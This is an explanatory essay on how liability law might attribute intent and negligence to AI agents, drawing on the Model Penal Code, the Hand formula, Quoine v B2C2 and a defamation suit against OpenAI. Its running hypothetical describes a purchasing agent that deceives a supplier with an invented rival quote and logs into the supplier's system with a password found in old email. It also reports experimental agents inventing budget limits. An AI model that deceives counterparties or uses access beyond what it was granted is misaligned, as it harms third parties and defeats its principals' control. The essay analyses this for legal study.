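# Attributing intent and negligence to AI conduct in liability law

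## What do intent and negligence mean in law?

Liability law determines who must pay for a harm and whom the state may punish for it. Criminal law handles punishment, while most compensation falls under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as battery, fraud and careless injury. Both rely heavily on the concepts of intent, roughly whether a person meant the harm or knew it was coming, and negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Judges and legislators developed these concepts for people and extended them to companies. AI systems now negotiate, buy, advise and drive, often without anyone approving each step, so harm can result from a step that no person chose.

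In an invented case, a furniture maker needs 40,000 steel hinges. A purchasing manager there gives an AI purchasing agent, a program that carries out tasks by email and on the web, a single instruction to get the lowest price. The agent tells a supplier that a competitor has offered the hinges for 15% less, though no competitor has made an offer. It also comes across a password to the supplier's pricing system in an old email thread, logs in, and reads the lowest price that the supplier's sales staff may accept. It bargains down to that price, leaving the supplier $90,000 worse off. Besides the supplier, the case involves the developer that built the agent, the furniture maker that put it into service (the deployer), and the manager who gave the instruction (the user). It raises the questions of who intended the lie and who was careless.

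### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Most crimes have two parts. The *actus reus*, or guilty act, is the forbidden conduct, and the *mens rea*, or guilty mind, is the state of mind that must go with it. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy, sets out both. The Code is not itself law, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions the Code influenced.

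The Code requires conduct that includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do, and it defines an act as a bodily movement. The manager's typing fits that definition, but the sending of the false quote does not, because no one made a bodily movement to send it. A prosecutor could blame the manager for failing to watch the agent, but an omission counts only if the definition of the crime covers it or another law imposes a duty to act. The agent itself is not an obvious defendant either, because the Code's "person" includes human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations.

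The Code has four levels of guilty mind, from most to least culpable. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the manager and the false quote.

| Level | State of mind towards a result | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Picks this agent because it bluffs, and wants the supplier bluffed |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Has no wish for lies, but has read logs in which the agent invents a rival quote every time |
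| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has seen the agent do it now and then, and carries on |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | Never opened the logs, though any reasonable manager would have |

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross deviation from proper conduct, so criminal negligence must be worse than the ordinary carelessness that is enough in a civil suit.

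The differences between these mental states are uneven. Purpose and knowledge are close together, as the Supreme Court of the United States observed in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), and a wider gap separates them from recklessness, which involves too little concern about a risk rather than awareness of coming harm. Negligence is different in kind because it depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, not on the defendant's state of mind. A Colorado jury had convicted Billy Counterman over hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and the state had needed to show only that a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court set aside the ruling that had upheld the conviction, holding that the constitutional protection of speech required proof that Counterman had consciously disregarded the risk that others would read his messages as threats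 of violence.

The Code also requires prosecutors to prove a culpable state of mind for each material element of a crime. If the crime is entering a computer system without permission, they must prove one for the entry and one for the lack of permission, and wanting cheap hinges doesn't satisfy either requirement. Where a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a manager who never thought about how the agent would get its price would not be guilty.

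Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts ordinarily infer criminal intent from circumstantial evidence, and that they convict corporations, which have no minds. Whether courts could ascribe intent to a machine in a similar way is disputed, and calling the agent's false statement a "lie" already leans towards the view that they could.

### Intent in tort

American law schools usually teach intent in tort through the case of Brian Dailey, who was five years and nine months old. In July 1951 he moved a lawn chair a few feet and sat in it. When he saw that Ruth Garratt was about to sit where it had been, he tried to move it back under her but was too late. She broke her hip and sued him for battery, the intentional infliction of harmful contact. The trial judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed the claim.

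In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back because Brian could have intended the contact without having a bad purpose. Intent also covers an actor who knows with substantial certainty that the contact will follow, whether or not the actor wants it to. (English criminal lawyers call this oblique intent, and speak of virtual certainty.) The trial judge therefore had to decide what Brian knew when he moved the chair. A person who realises only that an act carries a very grave risk, and does it anyway, may be negligent or even reckless, but lacks the intent required for battery.

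This line is awkward to apply to software that people run repeatedly. Suppose the manager knows the agent invents a rival quote in 5% of negotiations. A lie is unlikely in the negotiation over hinges, but across a hundred negotiations, if they are independent, the chance of at least one lie is above 99%. The manager is therefore almost certain that some supplier will hear a lie, but doesn't know which one. The Washington judges asked whether Brian knew that *this plaintiff* would try to sit down. On that wording, the manager's knowledge is probably too general to count as intent towards the hinge supplier, and looks much more like recklessness.

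### The elements of negligence

A person who sues for negligence must prove every element of the claim. American lawyers traditionally list four: duty, breach, causation and harm. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found that every state, with perhaps two exceptions, used a four-element account. Owen (2009), in *Figuring Foreseeability*, counts five by splitting causation into factual and proximate cause. The wrong is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If a glut of hinges would have driven the supplier down to the same price, the false quote cost it nothing. Proximate cause, which newer texts call scope of liability, requires the harm to be connected closely enough to the wrong that it is fair to make the wrongdoer pay.

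Breach means falling below the standard of care, which courts set by imagining a reasonable person in the defendant's place. In the classic case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English landholder named Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land. For five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire. His stock was insured, and he replied that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the stack, which may have made things worse. The hay ignited by itself, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected that test because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The jury should instead ask what a man of ordinary prudence would have done, a rule the judges treated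 as long established.

Courts don't lower the standard of care for a defendant of below-average intelligence, but they may hold an expert to a stricter one. In *Blyth v. Birmingham*, a nineteenth-century case about a water company's iced-up fire plug, Baron Alderson asked whether any man could have foreseen the accident, and was told that "a scientific man" could. Alderson found no evidence of negligence to put to a jury. Owen quotes a passage on expert knowledge from the American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that courts often follow. Under that passage, the test assumes that the defendant has the knowledge of a reasonable person, or any higher knowledge the defendant actually has. A developer that has seen its agents misuse passwords in the laboratory therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the public didn't know about such behavior.

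### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand used algebra to express how much care is reasonable in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster badly adjusted the ropes on a row of barges in New York. Six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller holed a barge called the *Anna C*, which sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. If he had been aboard, he could not have kept the barges from drifting, because the two men would have ignored him. But he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat. His absence was therefore a factual cause of the sinking but not of the collision, and the court treated the two losses separately.

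Was it careless of the barge's owner to have nobody aboard? Hand wrote that this depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded and barges were constantly moving. The owner recovered only two thirds of its loss from the sinking.

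Suppose a failure of the purchasing agent could cost other businesses $50 million, and its developer could run a $200,000 test before release. Without the test, the chance of such a failure is 1%, an expected loss of $500,000. With the test and the repairs it leads to, the chance falls to 0.2%, an expected loss of $100,000. The test costs $200,000 and reduces the expected loss by $400,000, so the developer is careless if it skips the test.

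The price of the test should be compared with the reduction in expected loss, (1% − 0.2%) × $50 million = $400,000, rather than with the full expected loss of $500,000. If the test cost $450,000, a reasonable developer could skip it because it would cost more than it saved. Hand's formula alone doesn't make this distinction clear. The draft Third Restatement, which Owen quotes, is more exact because it weighs the burden of precautions that "eliminate or reduce" the risk of harm.

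The result depends on the estimates. If the same $200,000 test reduced the chance of failure only to 0.7%, it would save $150,000, less than it costs, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Few developers can measure the chance of a rare failure precisely enough to tell 0.2% from 0.7%. Hand did not claim such precision either. He offered the algebra to make the idea clearer, and wrote that no general rule determines when a bargee's absence makes the owner liable.

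### Where foreseeability comes in

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Owen finds that foreseeability plays a different role in each of three of the elements of negligence.

Foreseeability helps judges decide whether the defendant owed this sort of claimant a duty of care at all. Other policies also affect duty, including one that hurts the hinge supplier. Courts have long restricted claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, and concludes that the developer owed the victim no duty of care under existing doctrine. The hinge supplier could well lose its negligence claim at the duty stage too, however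 foreseeable the fraud was. The draft Third Restatement would remove foreseeability from duty. Owen opposes that and would keep it as part of how judges screen cases before they reach a jury.

In deciding breach, the P and L in Hand's formula are the foreseeable probability and severity of harm. All the foreseeable risks of the conduct count together, including risks the defendant did not know of but should have, sometimes because a prudent person would have investigated.

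Foreseeability also limits the scope of liability by excluding harms outside the risk that made the conduct careless. In Owen's example, a man hands a loaded shotgun to a ten-year-old girl, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because she might shoot someone, and a broken toe arguably comes from a different hazard. The claimant has to show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not its extent or exactly how it came about. The outcome then depends almost entirely on how broadly one describes the type. It is easy to foresee that an AI agent will cheat a supplier, but harder to foresee that it will find a password in an old email and read the supplier's secret prices. Owen criticizes the draft Restatement for leaving this choice to courts and juries with little guidance.

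### Liability that does not depend on the defendant's own carelessness

Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that another commits. The employee must have acted within the scope of the job, which excludes a "frolic", meaning conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. A human buyer who invented a rival quote to save the furniture maker money would probably be acting within that scope. Ramakrishnan gives the contrasting example of an AI agent that goes shopping for party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange, which even a generous court would struggle to call part of the task. Applying the doctrine to any AI agent is also difficult because software is not a legal person, so strictly speaking it commits no tort for which its employer could be liable.

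A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, as opposed to a mistake in making one copy of it. Claimants often prove it by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, such as an agent that can use only the passwords its user has given it. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. Gervais and Nay note that courts have traditionally classed software as information or a service, so claimants mostly could not sue over design defects and had to prove a specific human error.

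Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. A defendant who took every reasonable precaution is still liable. In tort it applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and some scholars would extend it to AI. Criminal law mostly confines it to minor offences, and the *Model Penal Code* allows it only for those and for offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

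### Judging the system and judging the people

In the hinge case, a court might judge the agent's own conduct as if a person had done it, or it might judge the conduct of the developer, the furniture maker and the manager. A verdict on one does not determine the verdict on the other.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, the model says yes, and the user is poisoned. The model took its answer from a database that the developer had attached. A person who trusted a reference work from an employer might have done nothing wrong, but the developer may have been careless in choosing the database. The hinge case can be the reverse. A human buyer who did what the agent did would have committed fraud, but the developer may have run every test that a reasonable developer runs, and the manager may have had no reason for suspicion.

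The supplier's prospects depend on whether it claims vicarious liability or ordinary negligence. For vicarious liability, the court would have to find that the agent itself did wrong, and nobody has settled whether an agent should be compared with a careful human buyer, other software, or both. For ordinary negligence, the supplier needs evidence of what the developer, the furniture maker and the manager knew, tested and ignored before the agent sent its first email.

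## Can the law ascribe intent to a machine?

The hinge supplier's best claim is fraud, because courts rarely make a careless defendant pay for purely financial loss. But fraud requires a speaker who knew that a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and who intended the victim to rely on it. The manager had never heard of the rival quote, and the agent that wrote it may have no mind. Unless a court can find the intent somewhere, the supplier will probably bear the $90,000 loss.

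The law could apply ascribed intent to machines, which it assigns to an actor based on outward facts, regardless of what was in the actor's mind. Courts already ascribe intent to people and companies. Scholars disagree about whether judges can do the same with software, and about who should be held responsible if they do.

### Finding intent without reading minds

When jurors infer a person's intent from circumstantial evidence, they are making a claim about that person's actual state of mind, and the claim can be wrong. Jurors could draw the same inference from an AI agent's emails, but it is unclear whether the agent has any state of mind for the inference to describe.

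Contract law avoids that difficulty because it can bind people without establishing what they actually intended. In December 1952, after several drinks at a restaurant in Dinwiddie, Virginia, A. H. Zehmer wrote a contract on a restaurant bill to sell his 471.6-acre farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000. Zehmer later said he had been bluffing to make Lucy admit that he didn't have the money. He and his wife both testified that he had whispered to her that it was a joke, too quietly for Lucy to hear. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia enforced the contract because Zehmer's outward behaviour had reasonably seemed serious. The opinion states that a contract does not require the parties' mental assent, so a joke that Lucy couldn't hear made no difference.

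Legislatures have extended this approach to software. Under a Connecticut statute, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The furniture maker would have to pay for its hinges even though nobody there had read the emails. These rules determine what a party promised, but an objective test of agreement can't establish whether a party lied, because that depends on what the speaker believed.

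Wilful blindness comes closer. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. If a colleague warns the manager that the agent's logs are full of invented quotes and the manager deliberately avoids looking, a court could treat the manager as knowing about the quotes. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw a similar conclusion about firms that decline to stress-test an opaque system when tests are available. That seems right only if the firm already suspects what the tests would find. Without that suspicion, the firm is negligent at most.

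The most common analogy for AI is the company. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the American rule for companies to *New York Central* (1909), in which the Supreme Court allowed courts to charge corporations with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents" acting within their authority. The rule left a gap, because a company could escape guilt if its managers divided up the work so that no single employee knew enough to be guilty. The leading case on closing that gap is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had made thirty-one large cash withdrawals, each with several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece, and the bank had a duty to report any single cash transfer above that amount. The court held that jurors could add together what different employees knew, and could also find a wilful violation in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

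The analogy is limited because, although courts can hold a company liable without finding one fully informed guilty mind, they still rely on what individual people knew. If one employee of the furniture maker knew that the agent could search old emails, and another knew that a supplier's password was in them, a court can attribute both facts to the company. But no employee knew that the agent was about to log in, so combining their knowledge doesn't produce that fact. Courts have also used the doctrine only sporadically, as the law firm Covington notes in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026).

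### Presuming that programs intend what they foreseeably cause

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that today's AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by acting through a program. Ayres and Balkin want courts to adapt two methods already used for actors that have no minds or whose minds are hard to know. A court can ascribe an intention to the actor, or it can ignore intention and measure conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care.

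Under one proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human actor would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and implement a program would have to act reasonably instead. Where people already face a stricter rule than reasonableness, the same rule would apply to AI. A company that uses a program as a fiduciary (someone, such as a trustee, who must put a client's interests first) would owe the highest care. In general, nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software.

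One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a chatbot that invents crimes when a user asks for a list of someone's offences. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They think it makes no sense to look for malice in a language model. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't research a story before publishing it. They would require developers to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its output and keep updating it, and a warning to users would not excuse a careless design. Users do have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin think a user acts with actual malice by writing a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, and then publishing it.

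Ayres and Balkin argue that human speakers get the benefit of a subjective test because it protects their liberty. In *Counterman*, the case about threatening Facebook messages, Justice Kagan worried that speakers would censor themselves if they were unsure where the legal line lay, or feared a court's mistake or the cost of a lawsuit. A program has no political liberty and doesn't censor itself out of fear. Ayres and Balkin expect the objection that listeners have rights too, and answer that courts don't protect a malicious defamer just because other people want to hear the speech.

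A developer can fear liability even if its program can't, so that answer is too quick. If a developer is liable whenever a jury finds its precautions unreasonable, it may block every question about living politicians, and readers would lose true answers along with false ones. The case of the malicious defamer shows that listeners' interests have limits, but not that those interests are too weak to justify protecting an honest mistake.

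In the purchasing agent's case, the presumption can establish intent but not knowledge, so it needs a companion rule about knowledge. A supplier that hears of a cheaper rival will foreseeably cut its price, so a court would presume that the agent intended the supplier to rely on the quote. But the presumption covers only the consequences of the agent's actions, and the absence of any rival offer was an existing fact, so the presumption doesn't establish that the agent knew of it. Similarly, the agent presumably intended to enter the pricing system when it used the password, but a prosecutor would also have to show a culpable state of mind about the lack of permission.

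It is also unclear how much the furniture maker's own care would matter. If the maker answers for the agent's ascribed intent as an employer answers for an employee's, it is liable for fraud however careful it was, but if it only has to act reasonably, it is liable only when careless. Ayres and Balkin's essay supports both readings. They also cite a December 2023 bill from Senators Kennedy and Warner that would have combined the two approaches for securities law. It would have dropped the requirement of guilty knowledge and made defendants strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

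### Treating intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay think the law should not rule out machine intent just because machines lack minds. On their account, legal intent has always done more than describe someone's state of mind. Contract lawyers use it to separate binding promises from idle talk, and criminal lawyers use it to distinguish deliberate wrongs from accidents. In tort, a finding of intent can broaden liability, limit defences and allow punitive damages. A judge can therefore ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional would serve the relevant legal purpose. If it would, the conduct can be called functional intent, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the law could treat as intentional for a given purpose without assuming consciousness.

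They separate attribution from legal status, which concerns personhood and rights, and from governance, which covers tools such as regulation and insurance. They propose five factors for attribution.

| Factor | Why it counts | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Conduct far from the human instruction is hard to call a mechanical extension of it | Strong: the manager asked for a low price, and the agent came up with the false quote |
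| Goal persistence | Courts treat adapting to obstacles as a sign of purpose | Fairly strong: the agent used a bluff and then a password towards the same end |
| Inducement of reliance | People who design a system to inspire trust can expect others to rely on it | Moderate: it wrote as the buyer's representative |
| Opacity | If nobody can reconstruct the system's behaviour, requiring proof of human intent may defeat accountability | Depends on the logs |
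| Deployment context | High-risk fields and vulnerable users justify a lower threshold | Weak: two businesses were haggling over hinges |

Gervais and Nay don't weight the factors, which are of different kinds. Autonomy and persistence are evidence of goal-directed behaviour. Opacity is a reason to shift the burden of proof rather than evidence of purpose, since a system doesn't become more purposeful just because its engineers can't explain it. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts might draw adverse inferences against a defendant who controlled a system but can't account for its behaviour. Deployment context is likewise a reason for strictness. Combining these factors fits their view of intent as a policy tool. But a judge who found intent mainly because a system was opaque and its users were children would be imposing something close to strict liability.

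Once a court treats the conduct as intentional, Gervais and Nay would use agency law to attribute it to a human or corporate principal. Principals who delegate discretion bear the risk of how the agent uses it, and "get the lowest price" is a very broad delegation. Principals are also liable for false statements that their agents make with apparent authority, which is authority the principal has led others to believe the agent has. In Gervais and Nay's experiments, negotiating agents made up budget limits without being told to, which makes the false quote look like an ordinary risk of the job. The password login is harder to attribute to the furniture maker. Nothing the furniture maker told the supplier suggested that its agent could enter the supplier's systems, so the supplier would have to argue that the login fell within the scope of the agent's work.

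### Reading intent from designs and logs

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, doubt that courts can rely on agency law here, because legal agency requires consent between two persons and software can't consent. They propose that courts use a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. They call this a permeable legal fiction because it lets a court look through the system to the human choices that shaped it. Corporate personhood is an opaque fiction by comparison, because the company can shield the people inside it.

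The proposed method uses three kinds of evidence. The system's goal-directedness stands in for intent, and a court would assess it from the reward function (the score the system is trained to increase) and the examples developers used to refine its behaviour. The system's predictive processing, including any risks flagged in its logs, stands in for foresight. Its safety architecture stands in for care, and a court would compare the safeguards with feasible alternatives, much as it would under the Hand formula.

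The degree of fault depends on what this evidence shows. A reward function designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, whereas a goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" suggests recklessness or negligence. A developer who rewarded the purchasing agent only for low prices looks careless and perhaps reckless. If the developer instead picked out negotiations in which an invented quote had won a discount and trained the agent to imitate them, a court could fairly conclude that the developer intended it to lie.

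Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to the litigation over RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. The US government alleged in 2024 that competing landlords gave the company private data and adopted the high rents that its software proposed. Price-fixing law requires an agreement, which is difficult to prove when the landlords leave their pricing to the same program. Mukherjee and Chang look for the agreement in the software's design, which allegedly required landlords to justify departures from the recommended rent. In a private class action, a federal court refused to dismiss claims based on a similar theory. The purchasing agent is a harder case because nobody at the furniture maker chose to have it lie, whereas the landlords had at least chosen software whose purpose was to set their rents.

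Mukherjee and Chang are weakest on foresight. They would charge a developer with constructive knowledge of any risk that its own system flagged. Suppose the log shows that the agent, just before logging in, noted that the password belonged to the supplier. No human could have read that note in time. It is good evidence about the agent but almost none about what the developer could foresee at release, unless earlier logs contained similar notes. They would also count knowledge embedded in the training data, but a model trained on much of the internet has taken in descriptions of nearly every known risk. They leave courts to decide how far this goes, with one limit: nobody is at fault if neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own processing would have revealed the danger.

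The same log is more useful for the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) that AI agents should have legal duties of their own. Developers would have to design agents to obey those duties, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, so the proposal needs a way to establish what an agent knew and intended. *Law-Following AI* describes an intention as largely a plan or disposition to further an end and avoid frustrating it, which software could have without having feelings.

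O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several sources of evidence about an AI agent's knowledge and intent. A court might treat the agent as knowing whatever information was in its input. Its instructions and training would bear on its intent. Its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before acting, could be used like a person's notes about what they were doing and why. Research into a model's internal computations might eventually show whether it foresaw a result. Jurors could weigh all of this together, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for corporations. O'Keefe and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not match how a model actually reached its decision, so the absence of incriminating reasoning is poor evidence of innocence.

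These rules would establish the knowledge that Ayres and Balkin's presumption leaves out. If the old email thread identified the password as the supplier's, the agent would count as knowing whose it was. The agent's input contained no competing offer, which supports an inference that it knew the quote was false.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider dropping the mental element. The *Model Penal Code* has an offence covering false or misleading written statements made to obtain property. Legislators could create a parallel offence for AI agents that make such a statement when a reasonable person, with the same information and cognitive abilities, would have expected the harm. The false quote would probably fall under this offence, without any finding about the agent's mind.

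### Duties without personhood

Gervais and Nay argue that a court can attribute intent to an AI system without making it a legal person, because attribution works one doctrine at a time. An entity that can know, intend and break the law does sound a lot like a legal person, but personhood brings many legal consequences together. A court that treats a system's conduct as intentional in tort has not made the system capable of owning property or committing crimes. Attribution also gives the system no rights and leaves responsibility with a human or a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, for example, the Third Circuit held that a recommendation algorithm's selections were expressive conduct and attributed that conduct to TikTok, not to the algorithm.

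In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but EU advisory bodies rejected the idea. Critics of AI personhood fear that it would protect people who should be held liable. As Mukherjee and Chang summarise the concern, an AI person could take the blame for harm while having no assets to pay for it, and no court could jail it.

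Gervais and Nay's replies work for proposals in which liability always ends with a human or a company. They are less effective for O'Keefe and colleagues, who would make the agent itself a "legal actor" that owes duties but need not have rights. They argue that rights and duties can be separated, since children have rights but fewer duties than adults. They acknowledge that slavery is the historical example of duties without rights and firmly reject it as a model, but they question whether society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely. Ascribing duties or intent to a machine therefore doesn't logically make it a person, but the objection has some force as a prediction about where the practice might lead.

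Company law may produce a similar result. Gervais and Nay point out that several US states already allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. That company is a legal person, whatever courts decide about machine intent.

### Intent that nobody had

Ascribed intent could also make people answer for a deliberate wrong that nobody chose to commit. This objection applies most strongly to Ayres and Balkin, who would replace purpose, knowledge and recklessness with a test of reasonableness. A manager who never opened the logs could then be treated the same as one who wanted the supplier deceived. Their argument about liberty doesn't answer the objection, because the manager, not the program, could pay damages or go to prison, and they themselves insist that human beings are always the real parties in interest. Their proposal is more convincing in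 the civil cases they discuss, defamation and copyright, than as a rule for punishment.

Gervais and Nay avoid much of the problem by treating criminal law separately. Under their approach, an AI's conduct could count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, where prosecutors would have to prove what the human defendants knew about the risk. Mukherjee and Chang likewise tie fault to choices that people made.

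But civil law can also punish. Damages for wilful copyright infringement can reach $150,000 per work, and a finding of intent in tort can lead to punitive damages. An employer whose human buyer commits fraud has at least employed someone who meant to deceive. Suppose the furniture maker tested its agent thoroughly and had no warning that it would lie. Ascribed intent may still be a fair reason to move the $90,000 loss from the deceived business to the one that got cheap hinges, but it is a poor reason to add a penalty.

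### What ascribed intent adds to negligence

Ascribing intent to the machine may be wasted effort if courts end up asking whether the developer and the deployer took reasonable care. Much of Ayres and Balkin's essay leads back to negligence and defective design. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate, and that tort law should move away from fault to strict or no-fault compensation schemes. *Operational Agency*, dated six weeks later, is their more conservative alternative and is meant to make tracing human fault workable.

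Fraud law compensates purely financial loss, which negligence law seldom does. In the hinge case, if a court attributed the agent's intent to the furniture maker, the supplier could win a fraud claim without proving that anyone at the company had been careless. Gervais and Nay add that if courts treat a system's conduct as having no legal effect, each human involved can blame the system's autonomy, and no one may be held responsible.

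O'Keefe and colleagues use ascribed intent for a different purpose. Immunity rules often protect governments and their officials from lawsuits, so the threat of damages may do little to stop an official from using an AI agent illegally. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. To train an agent to avoid fraud, a developer needs some account of what would count as fraud by that agent.

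The case for ascribing intent is much weaker when someone suffers a physical injury. If the agent had bought weak hinges and a cupboard door had fallen on a customer, the customer could sue for negligence or over a defective product. Ascribing intent to the agent would add little to that claim except a chance of punitive damages.

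## How have courts decided claims that turn on what a machine knew?

Judges faced with a program's apparent knowledge have mostly looked instead at what a person or company knew. The fullest discussion is in a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades that computers made without the traders' knowledge.

### A trading program and its programmer

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market supplied with offers, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords and forgot to make matching changes to that program, which stopped placing orders. Over six days the offers on the exchange thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two traders who had borrowed the currency ether might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

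The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software calculated prices from other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had realised that there might one day be no orders to calculate from, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price at the time of the trades was about 0.04. In thirteen trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

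Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew about the mistake. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if that party acted unconscionably. Either way, the defence depended on what B2C2 knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening.

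In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine asked the Singapore Court of Appeal to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal. Four of the five judges rejected this as "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority asked whether its programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They counted anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a mistake and lets the program keep running can't plead ignorance.

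Boonen had no such knowledge. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He thought a sale at that price unlikely, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority added that the traders' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost the contract claim.

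Lord Mance dissented, relying heavily on an email that Boonen sent to Quoine's support team at 6.15 on the morning after the trades, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to matter, and that it suggested Boonen had not planned to profit from a breakdown. Mance thought it showed what any reasonable trader would have realised at once. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought with full knowledge of the circumstances. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that doing so would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

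Mance's best point is that a judge deciding whether a seller spotted a buyer's mistake normally looks at the market on the day of the sale, while the majority's test depends mainly on what a programmer thought many months earlier. Under that test, a seller is safest when nobody could have imagined the accident. The majority's best answer is that traders can negotiate in advance for a right to cancel abnormal trades. Mance replied that people could say the same about most situations in which the law gives relief for mistake.

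The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, but determinism is not quite the right dividing line. Engineers can set up a language model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, and still nobody will have chosen that answer. The test was workable because Boonen had typed in the number 10, so a court could ask him why. No programmer wrote the false quote about the hinges. A model produced it after learning from a huge number of examples, so a judge can't ask what the programmer was thinking when writing that line. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

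The rule about later knowledge applies better to the purchasing agent. A manager who reads in the logs that the agent invents quotes, but keeps using it, has the kind of knowledge that the majority would count. Mance's test also applies, because it doesn't depend on the programmer's thoughts. But it requires an error that anyone would recognise immediately, such as a price 250 times too high. A rival's offer of 15% less wouldn't qualify, because it looks like ordinary business.

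### A false accusation from ChatGPT

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights nonprofit. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Mind Matters' *Case Study* (2025) reports that Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, and that ChatGPT repeatedly replied that it couldn't read documents, but he kept pressing until it gave a summary. He confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

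Defamation claimants in the United States have to prove fault as well as a false and damaging statement. The judge, Tracie Cason, considered both negligence and actual malice, the level of fault that a public figure must prove. Ayres and Balkin thought it senseless to look for malice in a language model. Cason examined what OpenAI, rather than its model, had done and known, and on 19 May 2025 she ruled for the company without a trial.

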